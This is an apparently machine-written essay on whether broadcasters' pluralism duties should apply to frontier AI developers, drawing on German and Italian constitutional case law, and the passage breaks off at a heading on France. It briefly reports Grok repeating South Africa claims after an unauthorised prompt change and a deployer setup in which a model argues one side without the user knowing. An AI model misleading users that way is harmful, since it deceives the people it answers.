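# Should the pluralism duties of broadcasters bind the developers of frontier AI models?

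## What is a pluralism duty, and what would it mean to impose one on an AI developer?

A pluralism duty is a legal obligation to ensure that a society's media carry the range of opinion within it. European broadcasting law has long contained such duties, some of which require a single broadcaster to represent opposing views in its own programmes. This narrower kind of obligation, which applies to one provider's own output, is a balance duty. People now also ask chatbots political questions, and a few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models behind them, known as frontier models. Some of the reasons judges and legislators gave for regulating broadcasters may apply to these companies too.

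Suppose a television newsroom under a balance duty is covering whether the government should raise taxes on the wealthy, a question that divides most electorates. It would probably book a guest from each side, or report the case for the increase on Monday and the case against it on Wednesday. Every viewer sees the same programme. A regulator who receives a complaint can play the recording, count the minutes given to each side and consider the week's output as a whole.

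A chatbot produces a new answer for each person who asks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, contains a sample answer to this question. The answer begins with the revenue for health care and schools and the argument from fairness, then covers the risk that investment falls and capital leaves the country, and ends with the considerations that a decision has to weigh.

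The rule behind this sample is harder to apply than its apparent balance suggests. OpenAI wants each view to receive attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how strong the evidence for it is. If two thirds of a country want the tax but its economists are evenly split, an answer weighted by acceptance would give supporters twice as much space as opponents, while one weighted by evidence would give them equal space. The sample also presents only two sides, leaving out people who would cut taxes on the wealthy and people who would tax wealth rather than income. A newsroom usually has a national audience, but the same model answers people in Helsinki and Houston, where the range of opinion on taxes differs.

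Someone also has to decide which questions are open. OpenAI wants its models to take no stance on whether euthanasia should be legal, to state clearly that slavery is wrong, and to answer a plain yes if asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. Few would dispute the last two, but questions that are neither clearly open nor clearly settled are harder to classify, for news editors as much as for AI developers.

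A pluralism duty also needs a unit of measurement. A newsroom can balance its coverage over a week. For a chatbot, the duty could apply to each answer, to the spread of answers across many users, or to the model's readiness to argue either side on request. The choice matters because a person who asks once doesn't benefit from balance in other people's answers. *Safeguarding media pluralism in the online environment* (Brogi and Albanesi, 2026), a background study for the Council of Europe, uses the phrase "audience of one" for this condition, in which each person receives a separate stream of information and there is no common programme to check.

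### Internal and external pluralism

Media lawyers distinguish two ways to secure a range of opinion. Internal pluralism means that one organisation carries the whole range, in its output or in the bodies that govern it. External pluralism means that many independent organisations provide the range together, and each may take a side. ERGA's *Internal Media Plurality in Audiovisual Media Services in the EU* (2019), a report by the EU's audiovisual regulators, traces internal pluralism to public service broadcasting and external pluralism to the European press after the Second World War. When the public broadcasting monopolies ended in the 1980s, legislators extended external pluralism to television. Content requirements and quotas serve internal pluralism, while limits on media concentration serve external pluralism.

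The law has usually relied on external pluralism for newspapers. No internal pluralism rules bind British papers, and most have a distinct political, social and cultural orientation, according to Euromedia Research Group's *Rules and practices on internal pluralism*. The reason is partly historical. Where one public station had a monopoly, a view it left out was not broadcast at all, while a reader who disliked one paper's editorials could buy another. There is also a reason of principle. A socialist daily that had to give half its pages to the free-market case would no longer be a socialist daily, and readers would gain little because they could already find that case in other papers.

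The division does not always match the one between print and broadcasting. The Euromedia Research Group reports that in Greece the public broadcaster ERT practises internal pluralism, but most commercial broadcasters follow a political line, and the country's plurality comes from the number of partisan outlets.

External pluralism works only when there are many outlets and they differ from one another. For AI, it would mean several developers whose models lean different ways, with users free to choose among them. Verhulst (2023), in *Steering Responsible AI*, makes a similar argument that, because no mediator of information is neutral, people should be able to choose among algorithms that reflect different values. Verhulst concedes that many users may choose whatever repeats their existing opinions, and that the cost of complying with such a scheme could strengthen the largest firms. The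 internal alternative is to impose a duty of balance on each developer. The case for it grows stronger as people use fewer models and those models become more alike.

### Where a model's answer comes from

A slanted television report can be traced to an editor who chose the guests and the cuts, but a chatbot's answer about taxes has several origins, and different companies may be responsible for them.

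A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of documents, most of them web pages, and the opinions in those documents appear to influence the positions the model takes. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined three open models whose training data anyone can inspect. The study sorted samples of the data by political leaning, then compared the positions in the documents with those the models took on 239 statements from European voting advice websites. Across eight policy issues, the average correlation was 0.88 out of a maximum of 1. In the collections used for initial training, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one.

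Ceron and colleagues stress that they found a correlation, not proof of cause. In their data, the collections resemble one another so closely (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model would probably match a collection it had never processed about as well as its own. The three models are also small compared with frontier models, whose developers mostly keep their training data secret. Still, the resemblance among the collections gives reason to doubt that a choice of developers will by itself bring a choice of views.

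In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains the model further on sample conversations and then rewards it for the better of several possible answers. Of the three models, only OLMo 3 had public data for post-training as well. Political documents formed a smaller share of this data than of the initial text, but they leaned further left, at about 4.5 to one in one dataset and 6.3 to one in another. The model's positions leaned the same way before and after post-training. Commercial developers also use this stage to shape political answers on purpose. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company rewards Claude for answers that fit a list of written traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify it as either conservative or liberal.

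The deployer's standing instructions, or system prompt, come next. This is text that the company running the chatbot places before every conversation, often without showing it to the user. Anthropic reports that these instructions can make a "substantial difference" to political answers, and changing them requires no training. On 14 May 2025 someone altered the instructions for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and Grok began to make statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised modification. The company has since published its prompts.

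Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, and the choice of sources then shapes the result. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted xAI's explanation that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it searched for what xAI or Musk might have said on the topic. To fix this, xAI added a line to the system prompt. OpenAI left web search out of the test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) because separate systems handle retrieval and source selection. That is reasonable for a test of a model, but a regulator who relied on the test would learn little about how ChatGPT answers questions on this week's news.

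### What the developer controls

The developer trains the model, and the deployer offers the public a product that runs on it. OpenAI's documents use the word differently, calling the outside companies that build on its models "developers". OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, so it chooses the training text, directs the post-training, writes the standing instructions and decides how the search works. When a bank or a political party rents the model through a programming interface, the developer still controls the training, but the customer writes its own instructions and can often decide whether and where the chatbot searches.

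OpenAI gives these customers wide latitude. In one example from the *Model Spec*, a deployer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and the correct response is a flat no with supporting arguments. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Anthropic likewise does not require its API customers to follow its standard of even-handedness. OpenAI has accepted stricter limits for its own products. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats OpenAI's commitment never to use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose.

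A legislator would therefore have to decide whether the duty covers every use of a model or only the developer's own chatbot. The wider duty would stop a trade union from building an assistant that argues the union's case, which comes close to banning partisan newspapers. The narrower one would leave the union free and apply where one company controls every stage from the training text to the search results. Developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could hardly comply with the wider duty, since anyone can retrain such a model and change its political slant.

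A developer's control is incomplete even in its own product. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully match the *Model Spec*, that training sometimes teaches behaviour nobody intended, and that no training process can cover every situation. It estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias, using its own definition of bias and one of its own models as the grader. That could still mean almost 100,000 such answers in every billion. No developer could obey a law that punished every one-sided answer, but developers could at least follow one that required them to test for bias and correct what they find.

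### Duties on content and duties on organisation

So far "balance" has described what the audience receives, but a law can instead regulate who makes the decisions. In Finland a parliamentary council controls the national broadcaster, Yleisradio, which has generally had a reputation for being unbiased, according to *Access to Information*, part of SGI's comparative survey of governance. A rule that creates such a council gives people with different views a place in the institution and lets the institution decide how its programmes treat subjects such as taxes.

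A content duty might require an AI developer to ensure that its model sets out the main positions when it answers a contested question. An organisational duty might require the developer to have a supervisory council, with members from political parties, unions, churches and other groups. The council would approve the written standards for political answers and see each change to the model's standing instructions. Companies now make these decisions themselves. At OpenAI, for example, anyone in the company can propose a change to the *Model Spec*, and people from several departments approve the final text. Outsiders can send comments.

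An organisational duty has the advantage of addressing the choices where they exist in writing, without requiring the law to define a balanced answer. This helps because, as Anthropic concedes, there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it. But a council guarantees nothing about the answers themselves, and whoever appoints its members gains influence over the council. A content duty gives users something that they or a regulator can enforce, but a public authority must eventually say what a fair answer about taxes contains.

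### Required, permitted, forbidden or wise

Arguments about balance duties tend to conflate four questions: whether a constitution requires the duty, whether it permits it, whether it forbids it, and whether the duty would be wise. If the constitution requires the duty, a parliament that fails to enact it breaks the constitution. If the constitution permits the duty, parliament is free to enact or repeal it. If the constitution forbids the duty, a court would strike the law down. Brogi and Albanesi note that Judge Jakab of the European Court of Human Rights used the first three questions in 2025 to classify measures against foreign interference in elections, some of which the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits, some of which it allows, and some of which it requires.

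Much confusion comes from mixing up these questions. A court that upholds a balance duty has decided only that the legislature may impose it. A constitution may also require a result and leave the means open. If a state must prevent any single company from dominating public opinion, it might break the company up, fund a public alternative or require balance in the company's output, and only the last is a balance duty. Whether such a duty is wise is a separate question. An American court might strike down a sensible law, or a European court uphold a useless one, because neither would be ruling on whether balanced answers leave people better informed.

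The answers can also differ by country for the same model, and by medium within one country. Germany's Constitutional Court has given the most demanding answer for broadcasting, holding that the legislature must act to secure pluralism.

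## How did Germany's Constitutional Court justify pluralism duties?

The Court's case law on broadcasting began with a dispute over who could own a television channel. On 25 July 1960 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's federal government founded a company, Deutschland-Fernsehen-GmbH, to run a second channel alongside the one that the regional public broadcasters produced together. According to Jäckel's short history of the Court's broadcasting rulings, *Eine kleine Geschichte der Rundfunkjustiz* (2026), Adenauer was already complaining about public broadcasting in 1950. He considered it a legacy of the British occupiers, who he believed had put public opinion into the hands of the Social Democrats. None of the German states would take a share in the company, so the federal government owned all of it. Hamburg and Hesse sued, and they won in the Federal Constitutional Court's *First Television Case*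 (1961).

### Scarce frequencies and high costs

Article 5 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, protects both the press and broadcast reporting. The Federal Constitutional Court began by observing that both carry other people's opinions and also influence opinion themselves. It therefore described broadcasting as both a "medium" of opinion formation and a "factor" in it, a formula it has used ever since. In the judges' view, this influence comes from choosing what to broadcast. Every station's programmes show some tendency, they said, particularly in its decisions about what the audience does not need to see, and this is as true of plays, music and comedy as of the news.

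Taken alone, the argument would give broadcasters the same freedom as newspapers, with no balance rules. But the Court said broadcasting was in a special situation. The judges admitted that the number of newspapers could not be unlimited either, but they said Germany had a relatively large number of independent papers that competed with one another and differed in politics and religion. Technical limits and the very high cost of programmes would keep the number of broadcasters small.

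The Court concluded that the Basic Law requires legislation to prevent the state or any single group from controlling broadcasting. The legislation must also give all significant groups influence in the broadcasters' governing bodies and a say in the overall programme, and set a binding minimum of balance, objectivity and mutual respect. The public broadcasters met these conditions through councils whose members came from political, religious and social groups. A private company could also meet them if its organisation offered a similar guarantee, and the judges suggested supervising such companies in the way banks and insurers are supervised.

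The charter of Adenauer's company laid down principles for programmes and reserved seats on the supervisory council for the churches, the Central Council of Jews, employers and trade unions, although the government nominated up to ten of at most fifteen members. The judges were prepared to assume that these arrangements worked reasonably well. But they objected that the state, as shareholder, could rewrite the charter whenever it liked, and that only a statute could give a lasting guarantee. The same objection could be made to any code that a company can amend on its own, including an AI developer's published rules.

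A justification based on scarcity holds only while the scarcity lasts. Cable and satellites were about to multiply the number of channels, and for twenty years the Court left open what would happen to the duties once they did.

### Why regulation had to outlast scarcity

The case came from the Saarland, the first state to legislate for private broadcasting. The company Freie Rundfunk AG had been trying to get a licence there since 1967, and in 1978 an administrative court referred the state's law to the Federal Constitutional Court. In the *Third Broadcasting Case*, decided on 16 June 1981, the court declared the rules for private programmes in German void. Among other faults, the law left licences to the state government's discretion and did not say how to choose among competing applicants. Frequencies in the Saarland were still scarce, so the judges could have relied on the court's 1961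 reasoning alone, but they held that the duty to legislate would remain even after scarcity ended.

This holding depends on an unusual view of broadcasting freedom. Most liberties protect their holder from the state, but the Court says broadcasting freedom serves the free formation of opinion, so it exists for audiences as well as broadcasters. Keeping the government out is necessary but not enough, because a company or a party could capture broadcasting just as thoroughly. The Basic Law also calls for a "positive order", meaning rules on content, organisation and procedure that let existing opinions be expressed as widely and completely as possible.

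On this view, a law that creates such an order shapes broadcasting freedom rather than restricting it. In the *Fourth Broadcasting Case* (1986), the Federal Constitutional Court therefore concluded that rules that serve only to guarantee broadcasting freedom do not interfere with a broadcaster's fundamental rights, so the state needs no further constitutional justification for them. This puts a company that objects to a balance duty at a disadvantage in Germany, because it has to argue that the rule goes beyond what the public's freedom of opinion needs. Elsewhere, it might simply argue that the rule limits its own speech.

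The Court still had to explain why competition alone would not produce this order once frequencies were plentiful. Part of its answer came from its 1961 judgment. Broadcasting influences public opinion however many channels there are, because a station on a crowded cable network still chooses what to leave out. But newspapers make the same choice, so this argument shows that a great deal is at stake in broadcasting without explaining why the press was treated differently.

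In 1981, the Federal Constitutional Court justified pluralism duties mainly on the ground that it was uncertain whether free competition would create a "market of opinions" in which the whole spectrum appeared. National newspapers were a reason to expect some variety, but the press had reached a certain equilibrium over its long history, and the judges could not assume one in private broadcasting, "at least not yet". Freie Rundfunk AG argued that a station funded by advertising needs the largest possible audience and so cannot serve only one camp. The judges thought this too uncertain to rely on.

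The Court applied a stricter test to a free market than to a regulated system. It justified regulation because a free market was not certain to produce balanced variety, though it never found that the market would fail. A regulated system only had to make such variety sufficiently likely. A defender of private broadcasting could fairly object that no evidence of the market's success could emerge while the law kept it closed. The Court partly met this objection by giving legislatures more latitude for trial laws, limited in time or area, that are meant to gain experience.

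The judges also feared that people with frequencies and money might gain overwhelming influence over public opinion, while opinions without such backing would never reach an audience. The Saarland had tried to prevent this by barring any person or group from acquiring half of a broadcaster's shares. But several shareholders may well agree on an issue such as taxes on the wealthy, and the Court found the limit inadequate because a mix of shareholders does not represent the different groups in society.

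The judges also argued that once broadcasting had developed in the wrong direction, the legislature could reverse course only in part and with considerable difficulty. They did not explain why, but one plausible reason is that politicians who want to curb a dominant broadcaster need its coverage to win elections. If mistakes are this hard to correct, doubts about markets and concentration become a reason to act early, because a legislature that waited for proof of failure might get it too late to do much about it.

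These doubts are predictions, though, and evidence could overturn them. If private broadcasting ever reached the kind of equilibrium the Court saw in the press, most of the 1981 argument for treating the two differently would no longer hold.

Freie Rundfunk AG also argued that viewers could inform themselves fully whatever a private channel did, because the public broadcasters already gave every group a hearing. The Court answered that even a few additional one-sided voices would disturb, if not destroy, the balance across all the programmes a household could receive. This is probably the weakest step in the judgment, because someone who has heard every side on public television is not obviously worse informed after an evening of partisan television. Five years later the Court took a more relaxed view.

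### The legislature's choice between two models

In 1981, the Federal Constitutional Court interpreted the Basic Law as requiring pluralism in broadcasting but letting parliament decide how to achieve it. A state may base its broadcasting system on internal or external pluralism, and individual stations have obligations under either model.

Under internal pluralism, each broadcaster's output as a whole must be balanced. The state must also identify the relevant groups in society, weight them fairly and give the body on which they sit effective influence. The Saarland had chosen this model but failed to meet its requirements, because its advisory committee had little power beyond giving advice.

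Under external pluralism, a station may oppose a wealth tax every night, but it still has to provide accurate, comprehensive and truthful information and show a minimum of respect for others. The Court did not say how a partisan station can also be comprehensive. Presumably such a station may choose its conclusions as long as it does not hide the facts that count against them, so a channel that warned of capital flight would also have to report how much money the tax had raised.

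External pluralism places the greater burden on the legislature. It must still ensure that all domestic programmes, taken together, correspond in practice to the range of opinion in the country. Parliament has to write the licensing conditions itself, because a government with free discretion could pick the broadcasters it likes. Where applicants outnumber frequencies, the law must give them equal chances. The judges mentioned that several groups with different opinions might share one frequency at different hours.

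### A lighter duty for private broadcasters

By the mid-1980s most states were admitting private channels alongside public ones. Lower Saxony passed a law to do so in 1984, and 201 Social Democratic members of the federal parliament asked the Federal Constitutional Court to strike it down. The Court first considered the state of the industry. At the end of 1985 about 18% of West German households could connect to cable, and little more than a third of those had done so. It was widely thought that advertising could support two or at most three private general-interest television channels nationwide. Such channels would have to attract a mass audience at the lowest possible cost, so programmes for small audiences would come second or disappear.

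These facts could have supported strict balance duties, but the Basic Law also permits private broadcasting, and the judges refused to impose conditions that would largely stifle it. Instead, they assessed the system as a whole. The public broadcasters reached almost everyone and, thanks to licence fees, did not depend on ratings in the way private channels did. They had to supply the "basic provision", a comprehensive service of information, culture and entertainment in which every current of opinion could appear. As long as they did so effectively, the law could demand less breadth and balance from private channels. The judges tolerated imbalances in private broadcasting that were not severe, which is hard to reconcile with the alarm in 1981 about a few one-sided voices.

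Legislatures still had to aim for the highest possible degree of balanced variety in private broadcasting. The judges saw that a supervisor cannot enforce this aim, because a system can only approximate balance, which has no exact measure, and by 1986 programmes from abroad could upset it at any time. The Court therefore set a lower requirement for supervisors and courts to apply, the basic standard, which focuses on serious failures that they can recognise and prove. Every current of opinion, including those of minorities, must have the chance to find expression in private broadcasting. No single broadcaster may exercise a one-sided, highly unequal influence on public opinion, which the Court calls dominant power over opinion.

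Under the basic standard, a supervisor reviewing coverage of the wealth tax would check whether supporters of the tax can get on air at all and whether one company's opposition overwhelms everyone else. The supervisor would have no reason to count minutes of airtime, because the standard does not require arithmetical equality between opinions or intervention over slight imbalances.

Lower Saxony's law also allowed for movement between the two models. Each private channel had to be balanced on its own unless it and the other channels together already produced a balance. The idea was sound, but broadcasters could not tell when the exemption applied. The Court wanted a clear rule and pointed to Schleswig-Holstein's law, which presumed balance once viewers could receive, in addition to the public programmes, at least four full daily programmes from West Germany of the same type and over the same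 technology. The state's supervisory authority could override the presumption by formally finding that balance was missing. The judges conceded that a count of channels does not guarantee balance, since four stations may all oppose the wealth tax. They accepted the count because it let broadcasters know what the law required of them.

If the authority made such a finding, every channel had to be balanced in itself. Lower Saxony had instead let its supervisors object to an individual channel when the overall range was lopsided, and the Court struck this down. An imbalance in the overall range cannot be traced to a single channel. If four channels oppose the tax and none supports it, there is no basis for deciding which of the four should change its programmes, so the duty has to fall on all of them.

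The judges also declined to require private broadcasters to set up internal councils of social groups. They accepted that such councils work better than outside supervision. The councils of public broadcasters choose the director, adopt programme guidelines and control the budget, whereas an outside supervisor mostly reacts after a broadcast has broken the law. But the judges reasoned that a private station would keep little of its private character if social groups made the decisive choices.

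A German state may impose a full balance duty on a private broadcaster even where the constitution requires less. North Rhine-Westphalia doubted that broadcasting would come to resemble the press market in the foreseeable future, so it required every private channel to express the variety of opinion by itself. At each local station, an operating company handled the money and technology, and a separate association, made up mainly of representatives of civic groups, was responsible for the programmes. Local newspaper publishers could hold up to 75% of the operating company. In the *North Rhine-Westphalia Broadcasting Case* (1991), the Federal Constitutional Court approved this design in principle and held that lighter duties for private broadcasters are permissible but not mandatory.

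### Stricter rules for a dominant broadcaster

The lighter regime depends on no private broadcaster becoming too powerful. In 1986 the Federal Constitutional Court held that legislatures are constitutionally obliged to counter dominant power over opinion early. Such power can arise because the market started with only a few providers, because large providers drive out small ones, or because two of them merge. A company may also run several channels or control them through other firms, so the law has to consider who controls a channel as well as who holds its licence. The further private broadcasting is from a working external pluralism, the more effective the safeguards must be.

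Lower Saxony's law combined several such safeguards. A company and its affiliates could run no more than one general-interest television channel and one general-interest radio channel. The Court ordered the state to tighten this limit, because the same company could still add any number of specialised channels and bring in others by cable from neighbouring states. If a merger ended the overall balance, each channel had to be internally balanced and could, as a last resort, lose its licence.

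The Court required a further safeguard where the state had only one private broadcaster and a single owner could dominate its programmes. One example was a programme advisory council with effective influence on what the station broadcast, which Baden-Württemberg's law already provided for. A sole broadcaster owned by several companies did not need such a council if its statutes prevented any of them from dominating. A private monopolist therefore had both a content duty and an organisational duty, the heaviest combination the Court imposed on a private company in the 1986 judgment.

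Power could also come from another medium. Many local newspapers had no competitor, and the Court saw an equal or greater danger when the publisher of such a newspaper moved into broadcasting. In Lower Saxony, a publisher with more than 20% of an area's newspaper and magazine circulation could supply at most half of the local segments broadcast there, leaving the rest to independent suppliers. The Court upheld this rule and insisted on reading it broadly, so that a publisher could not escape it by becoming the broadcaster itself.

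### The Court's answer to platforms and algorithms

When new media appeared, the Court usually made sure that public broadcasters could use them. Baden-Württemberg had tried to bar its public broadcasters from on-demand audio and video services unless a special law permitted it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Fifth Broadcasting Case* (1987) removed this barrier before such services were technically feasible. The judges responded to the internet in much the same way.

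On 18 July 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court (2018) ruled on whether households must pay the broadcasting fee, then €17.50 a month, even if they own no television or radio. Such a fee is lawful only if the payer gets an individual benefit in return. The judges therefore had to explain what public broadcasting offers that the market does not, which led them to discuss online media.

The Court's account of the internet resembles its 1981 reasoning, with new examples. In its view, having many providers does not by itself bring variety. Platforms encourage concentration among the companies that produce, distribute and select content, and advertising favours whatever appeals to a mass audience. Because platforms earn more when people stay longer, their algorithms may tailor content to each user's preferences and so reinforce existing opinions. Search engines filter results before users see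 them, partly according to payment and clicks. Users now have to judge for themselves whether material is reliable, where professional editors would once have checked it.

The Court concluded from this diagnosis that public broadcasters' task had become more important, but it imposed no balance duty on platforms. Public broadcasters must provide thoroughly researched information, separate fact from opinion and act as a counterweight to the rest of the media. The judges repeated that private broadcasters must also provide balanced and diverse reporting, though to a lesser degree. They upheld the fee, except for second homes.

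Three years later, the Federal Constitutional Court's *State Treaty on the Financing of Public Broadcasting* (2021) repeated this analysis almost unchanged. The judges added filter bubbles, fake news and deep fakes to the list of dangers, citing a report by the federal parliament's study commission on artificial intelligence. Saxony-Anhalt, alone among the sixteen states, had blocked an increase of 86 cents in the monthly fee. The Court held that the state had violated the freedom of the public broadcasters and provisionally put the increase into effect, so the remedy was again money for public broadcasting.

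These decisions leave open whether a legislature may, or even must, require balance from a platform. Both cases were about the fee, no platform was a party, and no platform law was under review. The judges described a danger from algorithms but did not measure how often it occurs. The decisions do establish that the Court does not trust an unregulated online market to deliver the range of opinion, and that its chosen remedy is a strong public alternative.

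That remedy depends on the states' willingness to fund it. In late 2024 the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF went back to the Court after the states failed to approve a fee increase from €18.36 to €18.94. SatelliFax's *Bericht* (2026), from a German media news service, reports that the judgment is expected in the first quarter of 2027, after two postponements. The fee stays at €18.36 for now.

### When public broadcasting itself lacks balance

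Public broadcasting is of little use as a counterweight if it is one-sided. A woman in Bavaria refused to pay the broadcasting fee because, she argued, the public broadcasters served those in power and did not offer diverse and balanced programming. The Bavarian court considered her argument irrelevant because the opportunity to use public broadcasting was enough to justify the fee. The Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest administrative court, disagreed in a ruling on 15 October 2025.

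Under its test, the fee becomes unconstitutional only if the whole output of all public broadcasters, on television, on radio and online, grossly fails to provide diversity and balance over a long period (Meese, 2025, *Broadcasting fee only considered unconstitutional in case of gross failure*). A biased talk show or a bad month does not meet that test, and nobody may withhold payment because of one. The judges gave no indication that such deficits exist and sent the case back to Bavaria for examination. If the Bavarian court finds them, it cannot set the fee aside itself and has to refer the matter to the Constitutional Court.

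Like the basic standard of 1986, this test applies to the whole output and allows small imbalances. It has not helped later claimants much. In *Rundfunkbeitrag, Rechtmäßigkeit eines Festsetzungsbescheides* (2026), the Bavarian administrative court VG Ansbach rejected the argument that poor programmes amounted to a failure of the constitutional mandate. Another Bavarian administrative court, VG Regensburg (2026), dismissed a similar claim a few weeks later.

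The media lawyers Tobias Mast and Wolfgang Schulz read the 2025 ruling as making the duty to pay the broadcasting fee conditional, according to Leibniz-HBI's *An “As Long As” in Broadcasting Law?*, a summary by their research institute. The 1986 arrangement is also conditional, since private channels have lighter duties as long as the public broadcasters serve everyone. A finding of gross and lasting failure by the public broadcasters would therefore threaten the fee and also remove the Court's reason for not holding private broadcasters to a stricter standard of balance.

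## When have courts in Italy, France and Strasbourg let the duty fall on a private broadcaster?

Italy's Constitutional Court (Corte costituzionale) started from the same shortage of frequencies as the German court but drew nearly the opposite conclusion about the state. In December 1956 the company Il Tempo-TV asked to run an advertising-funded television service in Lazio, Campania and Tuscany. The ministry refused because RAI, the national broadcaster, had held an exclusive concession since 1952. The company challenged the monopoly and lost in the court's *Sentenza 59/1960* (1960).

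The Italian Constitutional Court reasoned that, with so few channels available, private television was bound to end up with one or a few owners who had interests of their own. Italy's constitution allows the state to take over businesses that tend towards monopoly if they serve an important general interest. The judges thought it self-evident that a state monopolist would be more objective and impartial than a private one. The German judges, a year later, counted the state among the dangers. But the Italian Court also held that a state that monopolises a means of expression must give people who want to use it an impartial chance of access. In 1974 it went further and called for a law that would open broadcasting to political, religious and cultural groups. Internal pluralism was thus a condition of the monopoly, and at first it bound only RAI.

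### From public monopoly to private dominance

If the monopoly existed only to prevent private concentration, the state had no reason to keep private companies out where there was no risk of it. The Court therefore opened local cable television to them in 1974 and local over-the-air television in 1976. Parliament passed no rules for the new stations, and their owners soon reached the whole country by having dozens of local stations broadcast the same pre-recorded programme at almost the same time. In 1982 RAI went to court against three such groups, of 26, 18 and 24 stations, which operated as Canale 5, Italia 1 and Rete 4. All three later belonged to Fininvest, Silvio Berlusconi's company. When magistrates seized the networks' equipment in 1984, the government issued decrees that let them keep broadcasting, and parliament turned one into law.

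A judge in Rome asked whether the national monopoly still made sense, since three private groups were now competing with one another and with RAI. The Corte costituzionale replied in *Sentenza 826/1988* (1988) that the oligopoly it had feared in 1981 had formed.

The best-known figures on Fininvest's power come from the parties to the case. RAI's lawyers put the group's share of television advertising at 63%, while an association of independent stations put it at 69.3%, citing a trade magazine. RAI also said Fininvest owned 4,255 of the country's 11,700 private television stations. The Court found that an oligopoly existed, but it adopted none of these figures in its reasoning and did not say how large a share makes a broadcaster dominant.

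### Why a balanced public broadcaster was not enough

In its 1988 judgment, the Court required RAI, the public broadcaster, to give a voice to as many of the opinions in Italian society as possible (internal pluralism). It saw limits to demanding the same of a private company, because the constitution protects the owner's freedom of expression and freedom of enterprise. The law therefore had to secure the greatest possible external pluralism among private broadcasters.

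The Rome judge had argued that competition between RAI and the private networks already provided pluralism. The Corte costituzionale answered that a public broadcaster and a single dominant private one could never provide it at national level. It reasoned that viewers should have a choice of viewpoints in the private sector as well as the public one, and that people with different opinions should be able to broadcast without being pushed aside by whoever holds the frequencies and the money. A balanced RAI lets viewers hear the case for a wealth tax, but it doesn't help someone who wants to run a channel arguing for the tax if one company has the best frequencies and most of the advertising.

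This argument is stronger than the German court's 1981 worry about a few one-sided voices, because it does not depend on viewers being misled. It also leads to a different remedy, because a dominant owner who balances his programmes still keeps everyone else off the air.

The judges nevertheless left the law in force because it was only provisional. They warned that they would decide differently if parliament took too long to replace it. Pace (2004), a constitutional lawyer who had represented RAI in the case, recalls scholars saying that the Court had announced that the law was unconstitutional but had not declared it so.

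### How many channels one owner may hold

In 1990 the Italian parliament passed a permanent law that let one owner hold up to a quarter of the national television networks, with a maximum of three. The frequency plan provided for twelve networks, nine of them private, so one owner could hold three, the number Berlusconi's group already had. Competing broadcasters sued, and the Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 420/1994* (1994) struck the limit down.

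The Court accepted that parliament could take account of an existing dominant position and reduce it gradually, but objected that the law had made the position permanent. The law had even strengthened it, since the ceiling of nine private networks shut out newcomers who could previously have entered an unregulated market. The judges also thought it irrational to allow more concentration in television than in newspapers, where a publisher counted as dominant above 20% of national daily circulation, because anyone could start a newspaper while television had room for only a limited number of broadcasters.

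Berlusconi's broadcasting company, R.T.I., made two arguments that other dominant companies could also use. It first argued that the 1990 law already required private broadcasters to be open to different opinions. The Court agreed that this was a principle of the system, but held that internal and external pluralism cannot substitute for each other. R.T.I. also argued that dominance should be measured across all mass media rather than within television. The Court replied that television needs its own safeguards because its messages spread so widely and affect people so strongly, though it cited no study of that effect.

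Their ruling did not take any channel off the air. A temporary decree let the existing networks continue, and parliament extended the arrangement until 1997. A new law then limited each owner to 20% of national programmes on terrestrial frequencies, but let owners above the limit keep the surplus network until the communications regulator decided that enough households had satellite or cable.

By the time of the Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 466/2002* (2002), the regulator had set the date at 31 December 2003 but reserved the right to postpone it if fewer than 35% of households had digital television. The judges concluded from the evidence that Italy would not reach that level in any reasonable time. They noted that cable was "little more than embryonic". They also found that the situation had got worse since 1994, because the new plan had room for only eleven national networks, eight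 of them private, and one owner still had three.

The Court left the 20% limit in place and accepted a transition period, but declared a transition without a fixed end unconstitutional. It made the regulator's provisional date final, after which the surplus network, Rete 4, could broadcast only by satellite or cable.

Rete 4 never had to leave the terrestrial frequencies. Parliament passed a new media bill, and the president sent it back with a message that, according to Orofino (2020), was mainly about how the transition would end. The law that followed in 2004 relied on the arrival of digital television and measured concentration across an "integrated communications system" of several media, much as R.T.I. had proposed ten years earlier. Italy's Court had correctly identified the problem three times without changing who owned the networks, which illustrates that a limit on ownership is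 much easier to impose before a company exceeds it.

### The balance duty that Italian private channels do have

The Court preferred external pluralism for private broadcasters, but it also let parliament impose a balance duty on them. A 2000 law requires every broadcaster to give political parties equal access, all year round, to programmes in which politicians set out their views, such as debates and interviews. Private broadcasters complained that the duty deprived them of their political identity and made them indistinguishable from RAI.

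In *Sentenza 155/2002*, Italy's Corte costituzionale rejected the complaint. It reasoned that private television operates under a state concession, which can carry duties. For instance, the law already required national private channels to broadcast news every day. The Court added that external pluralism might not give every political opinion a hearing while there were few broadcasters. It considered lighter rules justified for newspapers because anyone can start one.

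The judges said the duty concerned how a company organises its programmes and so barely affected its freedom of expression. That is hard to accept, because a channel that has to host the other side on equal terms carries opinions it might not have chosen, and choosing guests is a large part of an editor's job.

Their better argument was that the duty is narrow. Outside election campaigns it does not apply to news programmes, where a private channel may add its own analysis and show its political line. It may therefore criticise the wealth tax in its news every evening, but when it holds a debate on the tax, the parties that support the tax must have the same chance to speak as those that oppose it. During campaigns the law also restricts news programmes, to keep broadcasters from influencing voters indirectly.

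The public broadcaster still has greater duties. Zaccaria, a media lawyer and former president of RAI, points to another 2002 judgment, on the licence fee, in which the Court said that all broadcasters must respect the general principles of the system. A separate public service is justified only if it does more than that.

### France: pluralism on each channel

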